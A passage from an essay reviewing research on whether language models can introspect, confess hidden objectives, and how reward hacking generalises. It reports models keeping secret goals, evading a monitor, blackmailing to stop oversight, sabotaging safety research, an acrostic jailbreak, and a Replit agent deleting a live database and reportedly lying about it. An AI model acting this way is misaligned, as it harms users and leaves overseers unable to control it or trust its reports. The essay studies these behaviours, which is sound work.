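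The model could have reached this answer by rereading the sentence, working out what it would have said, and seeing that "bread" didn't fit. Or it could have checked its earlier activations for any sign that it had been about to say "bread". To find out which, Lindsey ran the test again and added the pattern for "bread" to the activations for the sentence, before the word appeared in the reply. The text was the same as before, but now the model tended to say it had meant to say "bread", and it made up a reason why the word had come to mind. In one example, the reason was so strange that the model then backed away from it.

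Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the matching pattern significantly reduced how often Opus 4.1 disowned the word, but only in certain layers a little over halfway through the network. To rule out an effect of tampering in general, Lindsey compared these results with trials that used the pattern for some other word. Adding the matching pattern too late, during the question about whether the model had meant the word, did not have a similar effect. The reductions were largest in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and smaller in many other models.

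So the model's answer depended partly on its earlier activations, which no reader of the conversation could see. Alexander's module lacks this kind of access. Yet the model's claim "I meant to say that" was false, because Lindsey had typed the word. The model seems to check whether a word agrees with its earlier activity. Such agreement is usually a good sign that the model produced the word, but the experiment made it misleading. Similarly, an electrical current in the parietal cortex gave Desmurget's patients desires that they accepted as their own.

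The model's stated reason for thinking of bread was a confabulation, so its reply combined a judgement based on inside information with an invented explanation. A reader had no way to tell them apart.

A model can have something like a real intention to report. When Anthropic's researchers had Claude write a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", they found it had picked the rhyme "rabbit" before it began the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The new line still rhymed, so the model had a goal in the strict sense, though a very brief one. If someone had asked the model in the first case whether it meant to end with "rabbit", the correct answer would have been yes.

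### Mostly apples

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts and two large models that anyone can download, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Both could detect injections, and neither gave a false alarm in a few dozen trials with nothing injected. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in between 4 and 54 per cent of its coherent answers, but it named the right concept in only 1 to 14 per cent.

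Its wrong guesses were surprisingly uniform. Of 4,733 wrong answers that named a particular concept, 3,542 (75 per cent) were "apple", and "dog" came second. Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21 per cent. If the models could detect part of an injected concept, they should have made near misses, such as "sea" for "ocean". Instead they tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected.

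Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models notice that something is unusual but not what it is. They think the models name the concept correctly because the injection itself makes them more likely to say the word. Further experiments support this. When the researchers changed the model's earlier "Ok" to the name of the concept, Qwen named the concept correctly up to 18 percentage points more often, but detected the injection at most 11 points more often. When they stopped the injection before the model began its answer, it named the concept much less often. Lindsey had already said that naming the concept was the less surprising part of the result, and suspected that the models invented much of what they wrote about their injected thoughts.

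Even the detection is unreliable. In many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection when the question was about a different model as when it was about Qwen itself. In one of the better layers, it answered yes in 29 per cent of trials when asked whether it detected a feeling of having hands, and in 16 per cent when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections in itself more often than either of these, so a bias towards yes doesn't fully explain its reports. In some trials, the models answered no although their middle layers had leaned strongly towards yes, so some of the information a narrator would need was in the network but didn't reach the answer.

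Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspected that the models were detecting anything odd, including odd text, rather than changes to their activations in particular. To test this, they added trials in which they left the activations alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's test, often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. When the researchers offered "someone manipulated the text" as a third possible answer, Llama performed close to chance, and Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues could not run this test on Claude because only Anthropic can alter its activations.

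They also argue that no test of this kind could establish introspection in the strong sense, where a separate process monitors the network's other processes. Everything a language model does depends on its activations. When it labels a film review as positive, it uses its internal representation of the review, but nobody calls that introspection. To show that reporting an injected thought is different, researchers would have to find the separate monitoring process inside the network.

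This is a strong objection to the word "introspection", but it doesn't show that the model lacks access to its internal states. When Lindsey changes the activations and leaves the text alone, a model that detects the change has information that a reader of the text lacks, whatever process it uses. The more serious limit is that it has so little information. A narrator that can detect only that something is unusual, and then says "apple", is not much help to anyone who wants to know its goals.

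Training can improve on this. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Rivera and Africa, who trained a model to detect injected concepts. When tested on concepts that were not in its training, the model detected up to 95.5 per cent of injections and correctly named 71.2 per cent. Singh and colleagues warn that such training may build a new mechanism for one task instead of improving a general ability. That would matter less if the new mechanism reported the states people care about, but a model that can detect only injected thoughts is of little use.

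### Teaching a model to confess

A model that can describe its goals accurately may still deliberately give a false account of them, which would be a lie rather than a confabulation.

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) instructed GPT-4.1 to pursue an objective and keep it secret. Objectives included sending a user a suspicious link during a tutoring session and booking only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more. When the researchers asked the ordinary model afterwards whether it had goals beyond helping the user, it always said no.

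The researchers then trained the model on 385 school-level questions, each used twice. The model answered correctly in one version and wrongly in the other, then had to say truthfully whether its answer was true. None of these examples mentioned objectives or secrets. Yet the trained model nearly always admitted to a hidden objective when it had one, and almost never claimed to have one when it didn't. It scored 0.98 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines these two kinds of accuracy, while the ordinary model had scored 0. By asking further questions, the researchers recovered 28 to 100 per cent of the details of each objective.

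The training mostly failed when the model practised admitting mistakes that the researchers had written for it, without learning to make them itself. It also mostly failed when the model had to disown answers it apparently believed. The training seems to have worked by teaching the model to report what it believed about its own answers. Part of the effect may be simple disobedience, because confessing meant breaking an instruction, and the trained model followed its instructions less reliably when a user contradicted them (61 per cent of the time instead of 72).

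The objective was written in the text the model was reading, so the confessions did not require access to anything hidden in the network. Li and colleagues also had the trained model answer questions about conversations in which the ordinary model had done the work. It detected hidden objectives only slightly less well than in its own conversations, though it recovered fewer details. An honest outsider with the same text could therefore do much of what the confessing model did.

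Li and colleagues warn that their results might not apply to objectives that a model acquires in training, since a model may learn to pursue an objective without being able to describe it. Anthropic trained a version of Claude to pursue such an objective, namely exploiting the biases of the programs that score models' answers during training. The model was reluctant to reveal this when asked, but the researchers found signs of the objective in its activations.

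After GPT-4.1 learned to confess, it completed its secret objectives about as often as before and was just as good at avoiding detection by a monitoring program. In this respect it resembles the version of Alexander's module that can read the robot's code and announce each shot but can't stop the laser.

### The same cheating, with and without permission

A model's words do influence what it writes next. Anthropic's researchers tricked Claude into spelling out "BOMB" from the first letters of other words, and it began to give instructions for making a bomb. It refused only after finishing a sentence, partly because its tendencies to be grammatical and consistent had kept it going. Similarly, Li and colleagues' model revealed more when they began with a multiple-choice question, because once it had admitted to a secret objective, it tended to stay consistent with that admission.

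These effects may end with the conversation. A story would have to affect a model's training to give it a lasting goal, and researchers have tested whether this happens using a kind of cheating called *reward hacking*. In reinforcement learning on programming tasks, a model receives a reward when its code passes a set of tests. It gets the same reward whether it writes code that works or uses a trick, such as a command that ends the program before any test has run.

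MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), as described in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), found that models that learned such tricks also began to behave badly in other ways, including reasoning about harmful goals and sabotaging safety research. When the training instructions presented the tricks as acceptable, a method called *inoculation prompting*, the models still learned to cheat but did not develop the other bad behaviour. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that this method works by changing what the model learns to associate with cheating.

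Jose and Stastny reproduced the result with Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that honest code would fail, and told it about the available tricks. In some runs they added that cheating counted as "aligned behavior in this case". By the end, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time, with or without this permission. The researchers then tested the models in other situations. In one, the model could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. In another, it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to monitor the model. Models that had cheated without permission behaved worse than before, while those that had cheated with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

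So the same conduct, with the same reward, led to different later behaviour depending on how it was described. Nobody had told the models in the other runs that they were bad. Jose and Stastny think the network learned in earlier training to associate this kind of cheating with bad behaviour, so learning to cheat also makes it behave badly in other ways. Bem's self-perception theory would predict much the same difference between people who cheated with and without permission.

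This looks like a machine example of tsvibt's hypothesis, except that the trainers supplied the interpretation instead of the models interpreting their own cheating afterwards. The experiments show that a description can affect which dispositions a model acquires, but they don't show that a model's own account of itself has this effect.

Jose and Stastny came closer to testing that by trying to make the model believe that cheating was permitted. Before reinforcement learning, they trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then defended this view when questioned, held to it in debates, and judged its own cheating more favourably. If a stated belief worked as well as an instruction, learning to cheat should not have harmed this model further.

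The documents made the model's misbehaviour worse. On an overall scale of misbehaviour, the four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five runs with neither documents nor permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36. This is the most extreme of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, so the probability of getting it by chance is 1/126, or about 0.008. The documents had already made the model somewhat more willing to use blackmail before it learned to cheat, but the difference remained when the researchers left out the blackmail test. The researchers suggest that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and bad behaviour in the network, even as they taught the model to speak well of cheating.

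In another experiment, documents that linked cheating to particular ethical views did work as intended, and models that learned to cheat then expressed those views. A planted story therefore seems able to direct what a model learns when the story creates a new association, but it may fail or backfire when it has to replace an old one. Questioning the model would not have revealed this difference, because the model appeared to have accepted the story in both cases.

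Giving permission in the instructions may not work reliably either. Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from it in the models they tested. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide bad behaviour until something in the context triggers it, so a model that passes the usual tests might still misbehave in other contexts.

### The deleted database

In July 2025, a programming agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database. Li and colleagues cite a press report that the agent lied about it when the user asked. Other reports quoted it as saying it had panicked.

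"I deleted the database" is easy to check against the record of commands, but "I panicked" is a claim about why the agent gave the command, and there are good reasons to doubt it. People who do something disastrous at work often say they panicked, so a model trained on their writing could produce the same words after reading the record of what it had done, just as Claude could explain how to carry the one. Even if the agent had detected something unusual, "panic" might, like "apple", be a familiar name for a state it couldn't identify.

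The agent's makers could test this by taking the conversation up to the moment before the deletion, typing in the command themselves, and asking the model why it gave the command. If it again said that it had panicked, its explanation would probably come from the record, because it had not chosen the command this time. They could also look for an activation pattern associated with panic and check whether it was present before the original deletion. If removing the pattern made both the deletion and the later mention of panic less likely, the agent's explanation would have some basis. Even then, the state might resemble human panic only in its effect on behaviour.

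Whatever the tests found, the explanation could still affect the agent's next commands. An apology might make the agent more careful, or it might make the agent keep acting like a programmer who panics. The user would be safer removing the agent's permission to delete databases than relying on the apology.
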